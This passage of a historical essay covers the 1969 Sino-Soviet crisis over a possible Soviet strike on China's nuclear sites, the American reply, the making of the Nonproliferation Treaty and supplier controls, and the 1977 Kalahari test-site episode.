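*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), which uses Chinese and Russian sources, argues that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and Moscow had then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. The Chinese had ordered the plan for the ambush seven months before the invasion, so the invasion cannot explain the plan's origin, but it may explain why they went ahead with it. The ambush alarmed the Soviet leaders without deterring them. China had been willing to attack a much stronger power, and they could not tell what it might do next.

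Moscow now alternated between offers and threats. On 21 March Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. The Soviets proposed border talks in writing on 29 March and again in April. Meanwhile Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the range of Soviet nuclear rockets. China answered in May that it would talk only if Moscow first admitted that the border treaties were "unequal," which the Soviets had always refused to do. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed a Chinese unit in Xinjiang and killed 38 soldiers.

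### A question over lunch

On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer with the rank of second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked "point blank" what the United States would do if Soviet forces destroyed China's nuclear installations. According to Burr (2001), *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, he presented such an attack as the solution to a nuclear proliferation problem. Stearman replied that he could not predict exactly what his government would do, but that it would view a major conflict "with considerable concern" and would want to stay out of it.

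Davydov was sounding out whether the Americans would acquiesce in a Soviet strike, not inviting them to take part. Acquiescence was the second of the two things Kennedy had wanted from Khrushchev.

Other Soviet citizens had raised the subject earlier. Secretary of State William Rogers listed the cases for President Richard Nixon in a memorandum of 10 September, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*. In the spring, Kosygin's son-in-law and a Soviet physicist, visiting Boston, had reportedly said that the Soviet Union would have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. In June, a science editor at the newspaper *Izvestia* had asked an American diplomat in Moscow how Washington would react to an attack on China. An Italian communist claimed that Moscow had put the question to the party in Rome. A Finnish communist, by contrast, said a Soviet leader had told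 him that his country could deal China a mortal blow but did not wish to do anything so "un-Leninist."

Rogers thought these remarks were "curiosities rather than signals." Davydov, a second secretary, was very unlikely to know what the Soviet leaders were discussing, and he had answered questions about a Sino-Soviet war from a group of congressional interns a few days before the lunch. Rogers put the chances of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty." Soviet planners could not be sure of hitting every Chinese bomb, they risked an all-out war, and the Chinese would rebuild. American planners had faced the last two problems in 1964.

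Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly." Rogers's own list supports Kissinger, since half a dozen similar remarks in as many months are hard to explain as idle curiosity. A government that wanted to be able to deny a question might well have a junior intelligence officer ask it. Kissinger added that the questions did not mean the Soviets intended to attack.

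### The leak and the American answer

On 27 August, nine days after the lunch, Richard Helms, by then director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about a possible attack on China's nuclear program. He did not mention that Soviet officials had asked Americans too. Newspapers carried the story over the next two days.

Two days after Helms spoke, academic consultants advised the State Department to "avoid any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Undersecretary of State Elliot Richardson addressed the issue in early September, telling the American Political Science Association that the United States would not exploit the quarrel between the two communist powers but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a major breach of the peace. This was the public reply to Davydov's question, though Richardson did not say what Washington would do.

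Kissinger also wanted a firmer private line. On 29 September he warned Nixon that the Soviets "may be using us to generate an impression" that they were secretly consulting Washington and that Washington would accept an attack calmly. He asked for instructions to American diplomats "deploring" reports of a planned "preemptive" (strictly, preventive) strike. Nixon approved, but Kissinger apparently did not pass the request to Richardson until 23 October, when the worst of the crisis was over.

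A 2010 Chinese magazine article claims that Kissinger warned the Soviet ambassador that Nixon had ordered preparations for nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Newspapers have repeated the claim of American intervention, as in O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*. Gerson found nothing in the American archives to support it. The closest he found was a contingency paper recommending that American forces go on higher alert if the Soviets used nuclear weapons against China. The same planners advised Nixon to do everything possible to stay out.

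### The airport meeting and the October alarm

Gerson argues that Helms's briefing made the Soviet threats credible in Beijing, because the Americans evidently took them seriously. He points out that on 27 August the Chinese leadership set up a group to plan air defense and evacuation, and the next day ordered the border provinces to mobilize.

The dates do not fit his argument very well. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so 27 August was over in China by noon in Washington on the day Helms spoke. The first order can hardly have been a response to him, and he had little time to influence the second. The Chinese had also known of such reports since June, when an official statement cited an American newspaper article about Soviet soundings. The killings of 13 August, which surprised Mao, better explain the orders. Burr adds that the mobilization also helped Mao regain control over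 unruly workers and students. The leak may have mattered more in September, when Mao had to decide whether to talk.

On 6 September, while he was in Hanoi for the funeral of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, Kosygin proposed a meeting. Mao hesitated for several days and then agreed. On 11 September Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at the Beijing airport, where the Chinese had put troops on alert in case his plane was carrying Soviet commandos. Zhou asked about the rumored strike. He said that China's nuclear capability was small, as the Soviets must know, and that China had enough to deal with at home. But if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, he said, China would consider itself at war and "fight to the bitter end."

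Kosygin assured Zhou that his government did not want war, but Chinese leaders reread the minutes and noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of an attack on Lop Nur only afterwards. Mao and his designated successor, Lin Biao, began to suspect that Moscow would use the coming talks as cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October they had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert, the only time it has done so, according to Gerson. Border talks opened in Beijing two days later. China had dropped its demand about the "unequal" treaties, and CIA analysts concluded that it had "flinched."

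### A plan or a bluff

Some of the evidence that the Soviets really planned a strike is military. In June they moved bomber units to Siberia and Mongolia, where the crews practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign that an attack is being prepared. But a government that was only trying to frighten China would have done the same things.

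The most direct testimony comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who later defected. In *Breaking with Moscow*, an excerpt from his memoir published in Time, he writes that the leadership "had come close to using nuclear arms on China" and that Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, had urged the unrestricted use of multimegaton bombs. Shevchenko was in New York at the time and heard this from Mikhail Kapitsa, a Foreign Ministry expert on Asia who said he had attended the Politburo's discussion. But in 1969 Kapitsa had told a Canadian journalist that a strike was "unthinkable" and that the Western press had invented the idea. Shevchenko is not an ideal witness either. He later described such threats with horror, but in September 1969 he passed one on himself, telling an American diplomat that the Kremlin would not shrink from using "larger-than-tactical nuclear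 weapons."

Shevchenko's account of Grechko may still be true, since defense ministers do propose such things. He also reports that Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, thought a nuclear attack would inevitably mean world war. Gerson finds no evidence that the leadership as a whole seriously considered a nuclear strike, though there is some evidence that it thought about a conventional one. The Soviets feared the Chinese army more than China's handful of missiles. They had a long border with China and a single vulnerable railroad to the Pacific, and Chinese leaders kept promising a protracted "people's war" fought by 700 million people.

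Soviet behavior looks more like pressure. Moscow asked for talks before, during and after the threats, denied each threat soon after making it, and put its questions to people likely to repeat them. Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, told Nixon in September that the Soviets were trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. American intelligence analysts reached much the same conclusion in 1971.

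Gerson treats the threats and offers as one deliberate strategy. Lüthi is more skeptical and sees a divided leadership, in which party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the army took a hard line while Kosygin looked for a way out. The Soviet archives that might settle this are still closed. If Lüthi is right, Davydov's question could have been a bluff to some in Moscow and a serious inquiry to others, though a calm American reply would have been useful to all of them.

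### China as a counterweight

US officials had called a Chinese bomb intolerable in 1963, and some in Nixon's government still saw advantages in a Soviet raid. William Hyland of the National Security Council staff wrote on 28 August 1969 that a limited Sino-Soviet war was "by no means a disaster for the US" and might be a "solution" to the Chinese nuclear problem. Kissinger praised the paper but drew a different conclusion from the crisis.

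In mid-August Allen Whiting, the China specialist who had foreseen the 1964 test, told Kissinger that Soviet deployments pointed to an attack and that China now needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union. Nixon had his own reasons to listen. He had written in 1967 that Washington had to come to grips with "the reality of China." He also wanted help in leaving Vietnam and concessions from Moscow on arms, and he could expect more from both communist powers if each feared that he might side with the other. A crippled China would not have given him that leverage. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had made a similar case in 1963, was now on Kissinger's staff and drafted the memorandum of 29 September.

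Kissinger thought that all-out support for Moscow might encourage it to attack China, while open support for China would be "practically to declare war on the USSR." So he favored public neutrality and small steps toward Beijing. Nixon eased limits on trade and travel and ended the navy's regular patrol of the Taiwan Strait, and Kissinger let the Chinese know through Pakistan. China released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing. By then, according to the summary of the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*, the Americans were exaggerating the Soviet threat to China to speed up the reconciliation.

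Under President Johnson, the State Department routinely gave the Soviet ambassador detailed records of its talks with the Chinese in Warsaw, as Sonnenfeldt (1969) recalled in *Informing the Soviets of our Talks with the Chinese*. From 1971, Kissinger instead briefed the Chinese on his talks with the Soviets.

### Soviet proposals from 1970 to 1973

Moscow raised the matter again in July 1970, at the talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, privately proposed that the two governments agree to act together to prevent a "provocative" nuclear attack by a third power or to retaliate against one. He did not name China, but the only other nuclear powers were Britain and France, both American allies. His offer of joint action went beyond Davydov's question. Nixon rejected the proposal. In September 1971 the two governments signed a much narrower agreement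 to notify each other of accidental or unauthorized launches.

The Soviets also proposed a conference of all five nuclear powers, which China refused to attend. In 1972 they proposed a treaty in which the two superpowers would renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger objected that such a promise would implicitly leave Moscow free to use them against China or Western Europe. In July 1972 he told Huang Hua, China's representative at the United Nations, about the proposal and said that the White House had discussed it with no other government.

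Kissinger's staff spent a year rewriting the Soviet draft with the help of a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow. In May 1973 Kissinger went to Brezhnev's hunting lodge at Zavidovo to finish the text. Brezhnev spoke bitterly of the Chinese there and hinted that something would have to be done about their growing nuclear strength. He warned against any American military arrangement with Beijing when he visited Nixon's house in California in June. Kissinger's memoirs are the main source for the Zavidovo conversation, and he had an interest in presenting himself as having refused. But the hint is consistent with what Soviet officials had been saying since 1969.

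Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. Each government agreed not to threaten or use force against the other, the other's allies or "other countries" in circumstances that might endanger peace. If a risk of nuclear war arose between them, or between either of them and another country, they would consult urgently. The agreement did not include the flat renunciation of nuclear use that Moscow had wanted, or any commitment to act jointly against a third country. Under its terms, a Soviet attack on China would have been a breach, but the Chinese still disliked the agreement because they saw two superpowers claiming to manage the world's nuclear dangers between them.

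That November Kissinger offered Beijing a hotline that could carry American satellite warnings of a missile attack within minutes, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive.

### The two refusals

| | 1963 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Harriman, on Kennedy's instructions, asked Khrushchev | Davydov asked a mid-level official; nobody knows on whose orders |
| What he sought | Soviet action, or acceptance of American action | The likely American reaction to a Soviet strike |
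| China's arsenal | None | By CIA estimates, fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a few bombers |
| The reply | Khrushchev denied that there was a danger | Stearman expressed concern; Richardson later did so in public |
| Secrecy | Historians first documented the approach in the 1980s | The CIA director told reporters about similar soundings within nine days |

Khrushchev had refused mainly because he could not let other communists see him helping the Americans against Mao. Nixon did not have that problem. He had no treaty with Beijing and did not even recognize its government, while the Soviet Union was still formally China's ally. If treaty obligations had decided the matter, Washington would have been easier to persuade than Moscow. Washington refused because it expected to gain more from an intact China, and because a war next door to Vietnam could have hurt American forces there.

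Thomas Hughes had predicted in 1963 that Moscow would become readier to accept force against China as the Chinese threat grew. He was largely right, but American interests had changed. The Americans had been most eager for a strike before China's first test, when they thought its bomb program depended on a few plants. Soviet interest in a strike rose after 1964, as China acquired missiles that could reach Soviet territory. By then a strike might miss some of the weapons, and Washington had begun to see China as useful.

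Neither government threatened to resist if the other attacked China. Khrushchev left the Americans unsure of his position, and in 1964 Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike without Soviet cooperation. The American answer of 1969 was also vague, but there is less reason to think it changed anyone's mind. Kosygin had been seeking talks since March, well before Davydov's lunch, and the prospect of an endless war with China could have deterred the Politburo whatever Washington said.

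## The controls the two powers did build, 1965 to the 1980s

Two weeks after China's test, Lyndon Johnson asked a committee of prominent outsiders, chaired by former deputy secretary of defense Roswell Gilpatric, how to keep other countries from building bombs. The members had George Rathjens's paper on a possible strike but instead recommended a high-level review of American policy toward China, in the hope that Beijing would eventually join "the society of nations."

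### The Gilpatric report

The committee reported on 21 January 1965. According to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, its members disagreed at the outset but came to agree that every new nuclear power, friendly or not, would make the United States less safe. They expected China's bomb to push India and Japan toward nuclear weapons, and an Indian or Japanese bomb to push Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and perhaps West Germany the same way. Some officials were tempted to let India or Japan arm as a counterweight to China, but the committee rejected this because it did not believe the spread would stop there. It thought the spread might begin within months, which was too pessimistic. The next country to test openly was India, nine years later, although Israel had secretly built weapons by then.

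The committee wanted a treaty first. It argued that measures against particular countries would probably fail unless they supported a broad prohibition that applied to many countries. Robert Johnson had met the same problem when he tried to justify a strike on China.

It also wanted officials to prepare economic penalties strong enough to reverse a decision to build a bomb, and to put "strong pressure" on seven countries to sign. It thought the Soviet Union probably shared the American interest in stopping the spread, because so many potential nuclear powers were near Soviet borders. It also thought Khrushchev's fall might have opened the way to "joint or parallel action."

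The members could not agree about the Multilateral Force or its proposed British variant, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. Several thought such a fleet might be essential to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, while others thought giving the Germans a larger part in nuclear planning would be enough. But they agreed that the treaty should not wait until the dispute was settled.

McGeorge Bundy warned President Johnson that Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that there would be no public discussion of them for the time being, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Johnson did not adopt the report, but over the next three years his government did much of what the report proposed.

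### Giving up the fleet

In August 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It would have allowed a NATO fleet as long as the number of governments or organizations able to use nuclear weapons independently did not rise. The Soviet draft, submitted in September, would have banned any transfer through alliances. Rusk and Dobrynin had begun this argument in 1963.

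By then only West Germany still badly wanted the fleet, and Johnson had told his officials in December 1964 to stop pressing it on the allies. In the autumn of 1966 Rusk and Gromyko settled on a formula under which the nuclear powers would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever." This ruled out a jointly owned fleet. The formula did not mention the American bombs already stationed in Europe under American guard, or NATO consultations about their use, and Washington kept both. When the Americans told Moscow in 1967 that they read the formula as allowing this, the Soviets did not challenge them.

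In 1963 Arthur Barber had seen the fleet as something Washington could trade for Soviet help against China. In 1966 Washington gave up the fleet and got a treaty that bound West Germany rather than China. That was probably the more realistic trade all along, because Moscow feared a West German bomb more than a Chinese one.

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegates in Geneva submitted separate but identical drafts, with the article on inspection left blank. The Soviets wanted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Six Western European countries already had their own inspectors under Euratom, their joint atomic energy organization, and did not want to replace them. Moscow was unwilling to rely on West Germany's allies to inspect it. Germany, Italy and Japan raised objections, and a State Department history of the negotiations describes a "NATO impasse" that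 autumn. The two governments filled in the article in January 1968. Every non-nuclear country would accept IAEA safeguards but could negotiate the terms as part of a group, which let Euratom keep its inspectors while the IAEA checked their work.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and it opened for signature on 1 July. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed American ratification, and the treaty came into force in March 1970.

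### How the treaty works

The treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and all others as non-nuclear. China met the cutoff, along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Washington and Moscow thus accepted the Chinese bomb in a treaty they wrote less than five years after Kennedy had asked Khrushchev about stopping it.

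The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons and not to help any non-nuclear country make them. The non-nuclear countries promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosives, including supposedly peaceful ones for digging canals or mines. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and the non-nuclear countries have complained about the lack of progress ever since.

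Many countries also wanted protection. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that if anyone threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council. India had asked both superpowers for a firmer guarantee the year before and was not satisfied. It had more reason to doubt the guarantee after 1971, when Beijing took over China's permanent seat on the Council and gained a veto.

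Inspection works like an audit. A non-nuclear member gives the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material and reports every change. Inspectors visit the declared plants, compare the records with what they can count and measure, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect in time whether a country has diverted enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A member may legally enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two hardest steps toward a weapon, if it declares the work and lets inspectors in.

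For the first two decades the inspectors concentrated on declared material and seldom looked for hidden plants. Iraq, a member since 1969, ran a secret bomb program near sites they visited regularly. They found the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. From 1997 the agency asked members to accept wider inspections under an additional agreement.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to the 35-nation board. The board can demand a remedy, suspend technical help and report the country to the Security Council. The treaty itself contains no penalty, and the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* lists the lack of enforcement provisions among the treaty's main weaknesses. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either step, and since 1971 those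 members have been the five recognized nuclear powers. A country may also withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

China and France refused to sign the treaty. The Chinese press denounced it as a fraud devised by Washington and Moscow, much as Beijing had described the test ban. France said it would behave as though it had signed, but in the 1970s it agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Both countries joined in 1992 as nuclear powers.

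### Pressure on allies

West Germany was the hardest ally for the United States to persuade to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had given up making nuclear weapons on its own soil in 1954, but an American paper written for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, in the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), attributed its reluctance to "one basic unspoken consideration": the Germans did not want to give up access to nuclear weapons forever while the Soviet Union still refused to let their country reunite. They saw little benefit in the treaty but knew that the pressure to sign would be tremendous.

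Kurt Georg Kiesinger, who became chancellor in December 1966, publicly complained that the superpowers were making deals over the heads of their allies. In March 1967 an American official advised colleagues to defend Rusk's October 1966 decision on its merits, and admitted that Washington was "victimized by our previous record" of supporting German interests, according to a note in the National Security Archive. As concessions, the Americans wrote several German suggestions into the draft, according to the Wilson Center's *The President’s Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral)* (1967). They also offered to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants so that German industry would not be at a disadvantage, but Moscow made no such offer.

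Kiesinger's government never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, within weeks of becoming chancellor, and West Germany ratified it in 1975. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, so American pressure alone does not explain his decision. But every West German government knew that its security depended on American troops, and some members of Gilpatric's committee had proposed telling the Germans that those troops would not stay if West Germany got its own bomb. Washington used the same kind of leverage on South Korea, which canceled its purchase of the French reprocessing plant in 1976.

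The Soviet Union had learned from China that nuclear aid could end up in a weapons program. It supplied the fuel for the power reactors it built in Eastern Europe and took the fuel back after use, so its allies had little plutonium to separate. Its best-known attempt to push a difficult ally into the NPT came in December 1985, when it agreed to help North Korea build a nuclear power station on condition that the country join the treaty. North Korea joined that month.

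That success did not last. North Korea delayed its inspection agreement until 1992, and inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it declared. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then without building the power station, so Moscow had no leverage left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Cuba, another Soviet ally, voted against the treaty in 1968 and stayed out until 2002.

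### Controls on what countries could buy

The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make it, unless the IAEA can inspect the material, but nobody had defined the equipment. From 1971 a group of exporting countries met under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write a list. Exporters called it a trigger list because exporting any item on it "triggered" the requirement for inspection. The Zangger Committee, which included both superpowers, published the list in September 1974.

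On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use them peacefully. India called the explosion peaceful. It had not signed the NPT, so it broke no treaty. Bidgood and Potter's *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* compares the explosion's effect on American officials to the lesson Moscow had learned from China.

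Washington wanted rules that also bound France, which had not joined the treaty and so was not in the Zangger Committee. In 1975 seven suppliers began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The London Suppliers Group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, grew to fifteen countries and published its guidelines in early 1978. A buyer had to promise not to use what it bought for any nuclear explosive, accept inspection of it, guard it against theft and get consent before reselling it. Suppliers also agreed to use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

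The Soviet Union regularly sided with the countries that wanted strict rules. Bidgood and Potter write that it sided with the United States more often than France, West Germany and Japan did. France and West Germany had business to protect, since West Germany had just agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. They helped block a rule, favored by both Washington and Moscow, that would have required a buyer to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, not only the ones it had bought. The suppliers did not adopt that rule until 1992, and they did not meet at all for more than a decade after 1978.

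These meetings gave American and Soviet officials practice in working together. For much of the Carter and Reagan years, the two governments also held high-level talks on nonproliferation every six months, and they continued the talks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. *Once and Future Partners* describes seven such cases of cooperation, most of them little known, including the one in which the two governments came closest to acting together against a single country.

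### A test site in the Kalahari, August 1977

South Africa's white minority government had begun studying nuclear explosives for mining. In 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, approved a device and an underground test site, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999). By 1977 engineers had sunk two shafts in the Kalahari Desert and built a gun-type device, the simplest kind, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The pilot enrichment plant had not yet made enough enriched uranium for it, so they planned a "cold" test in August 1977 with depleted uranium, which could not produce a nuclear explosion, and a real one in 1978.

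On 6 August the Soviet Union told the United States about the site. Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, on 8 August, and Soviet diplomats gave similar warnings to France and West Germany.

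How Moscow found the site is still uncertain. The usual account is that a Soviet satellite spotted it, but Bidgood and Potter think sharing the information probably put a Soviet spy in South Africa at risk. An American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July, a month before the warning, and nobody has established when American analysts first studied the pictures.

Washington wanted to judge the Soviet claim for itself. A draft reply of 10 August, held by the National Security Archive, asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. The American embassy meanwhile raised the charge with the South Africans, who answered that their program was peaceful.

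On 13 August Philip Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, told the acting secretary of state that American intelligence now thought the site was probably a nuclear test facility. He proposed a plan with short deadlines because a conference against apartheid would open in Lagos on 22 August, and other governments might take the matter to the Security Council before Washington acted.

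Under the plan, the American ambassador would warn Pretoria of "the most serious consequences" of a test. The United States would ask France, the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power program, to join in demanding an inspection of the site, perhaps with Canada or the IAEA to make the findings credible. If South Africa refused, the United States would end nuclear cooperation. Officials would make sure that Israel did not associate itself with South Africa, and would ask Moscow to do nothing for a week that might interfere. Farley thought the South Africans were very unlikely to let inspectors confirm that they had a test site. He was willing to let them dismantle it without admitting what it was, if they also gave up testing, accepted inspection of all their nuclear plants and joined the NPT.

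On 19 August Washington settled for less and instructed the embassy not to push South Africa into an "intransigent position" over inspection. The United States would "at this time take South Africa's word," according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977), if Pretoria gave three assurances: that it did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives for any purpose, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never test any. The Americans insisted on the words "for any purpose" because India had called its own nuclear explosion "peaceful."

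Britain, France and West Germany joined the effort. The Soviet Union did not take part directly, because it had no relations with the South African government. White House officials told the *New York Times* that Carter and Brezhnev exchanged several messages and then stopped (report carried by NZPA, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*). Soviet newspapers kept accusing the United States, NATO and Israel of helping South Africa build the bomb, but Soviet officials discussed intelligence with the Americans in private. James Leonard, the American ambassador at the UN, found Gromyko's speech there that September "careful and moderate."

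Carter announced South Africa's assurances on 23 August. A week later the South African finance minister, Owen Horwood, said that if his country wished to do other things with its nuclear potential it would "jolly well do so," and the foreign minister had to intervene, according to the Press (1977).

### What South Africa built anyway

The South Africans covered the shafts with concrete and abandoned the site. The two rivals got what they wanted in less than three weeks, without force or a formal agreement between them. The pressure prevented the nuclear explosion planned for 1978, since the test planned for August would not have been a nuclear explosion.

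South Africa did not need that test to get a bomb. A gun-type weapon is simple enough that the United States used one on Hiroshima without testing it first. On 22 August, the day before Carter's announcement, his national security adviser reported that American intelligence analysts saw no foreseeable circumstances in which South Africa would end its weapons program, and no credible Western threat that would prevent a test once its leaders had decided on one (Brzezinski 1977, *Information Items*). The analysts wrongly assumed that South Africa could test within weeks, but they were right that the weapons program would continue. South Africa took its first highly enriched uranium from the pilot plant in January 1978 and completed a device with a live core in November 1979. An accident had shut the plant that August, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. The shutdown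 probably delayed the arsenal more than diplomacy had. By the late 1980s South Africa had six weapons.

It may also have been involved in a nuclear test. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash near southern Africa, of the kind that a nuclear explosion makes. A panel of scientists that Carter appointed thought the flash was probably not from a nuclear explosion, but the CIA and several government laboratories disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory traced a sound to the Prince Edward Islands, which South Africa controlled, according to the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016). South Africa had no complete device at the time, so some suspect that Israel carried out a test, alone or with South African help.

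F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. In *Disarming Apartheid*, the historian Robin Möser mainly credits the end of the Cold War, which reduced the threat from neighbors aligned with Moscow and Cuba (reviewed in MacKinnon 2025). He also found that Pretoria wanted those neighbors to sign first, and that Washington and Moscow together pressed them to. This second joint effort was easier because de Klerk already wanted to give up the bomb.

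### The countries that got away

Gilpatric's committee had named seven countries to press, and four of them eventually joined as non-nuclear states. The second column gives the main measure the committee suggested for each.

| Country | Measure suggested in 1965 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | More say in nuclear planning, or a shared fleet | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
| Japan | Reaffirm the American defense commitment | Signed 1970, ratified 1976 |
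| Sweden | Pressure to sign | Ratified 1970 |
| Egypt | Warnings, and measures to reverse any decision to build | Signed 1968, ratified 1981 |
| France | No help with its nuclear tests | Joined 1992 as a nuclear power |
| India | Assurances against nuclear attack; reconsider aid if it built a bomb | Never signed; tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Israel | Withdraw assurances against being overrun if it built a bomb | Never signed; undeclared weapons |

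Washington did not carry out the threat to Israel. By most accounts Israel had put together its first crude weapons by the time of the June 1967 war. In September 1969 Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona soon ended. Nixon wanted Israel as a partner against Soviet influence in the Middle East, and he judged that a bomb nobody admitted to would do less harm than an open quarrel over it.

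India was closer to Moscow and had signed a treaty of friendship with it in 1971. The Soviet Union said little against the 1974 test and later sold India heavy water for its reactors after Canada had cut off its supplies, though it insisted on safeguards. The American response was also mild. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, did not want to damage relations with India over a test that had already taken place, and the United States kept shipping fuel to an Indian power station for several years.

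Pakistan started its bomb program after losing a war to India in 1971 and sped it up after the Indian test. France, under American pressure, backed out of building Pakistan a reprocessing plant in 1978, but Pakistan was already enriching uranium with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration arranged $3.2 billion in aid and waived the law that had cut off the earlier aid. According to American intelligence reports of the early 1980s, Pakistan also received help with its bomb design from China, which had not signed the treaty or joined any of the suppliers' groups.

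## Why rivals refused joint force but shared controls

Scholars have explained at length why governments attack nuclear plants and why the United States and the Soviet Union jointly wrote rules against the spread of the bomb. They have paid less attention to how a government decides whether to help with or tolerate a rival's attack on a third country, as Khrushchev had to in July 1963 and Nixon in August 1969. Their theories still help here, because a partner weighs many of the same things as an attacker.

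### Other governments that asked

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also describes attacks that governments considered but dropped, in several cases after seeking another government's help.

| When | Who approached whom | Target | Result |
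|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | United States to Soviet Union | China's plants | Khrushchev denied there was a danger |
| 1969 | Soviet Union to United States | China's plants | Washington expressed concern |
| 1970s | Soviet Union to United States | South Africa's enrichment plant | No positive response |
| 1977 | Israel to Iran | Iraq's nuclear program | Iran was not interested |
| After June 1981 | Libya to Iraq and the Soviet Union | Israel's reactor at Dimona | Little interest |
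| 1980s | India, hoping to act with Israel | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | India called off the raid |
| 2007 | Israel to United States | Syria's reactor | George W. Bush declined and Israel bombed it alone |

The South African entry is doubtful. Fuhrmann gives no year for the Soviet request, and in his August 1977 letter to Carter, Brezhnev asked only for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power. The list is also incomplete, because records of such conversations usually come out decades later, if at all.

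Friends turned down these requests as readily as rivals did. Bush wrote in a memoir that the US Air Force could easily have destroyed the Syrian reactor but that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback." Indian officials feared that other governments would condemn them. Iran changed its mind only after Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Within days Iranian jets had bombed Osiraq, Iraq's research reactor, though they did little damage. Once Iran was at war, a raid on Iraq exposed it to little further harm.

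### Who attacks, and what a raid buys

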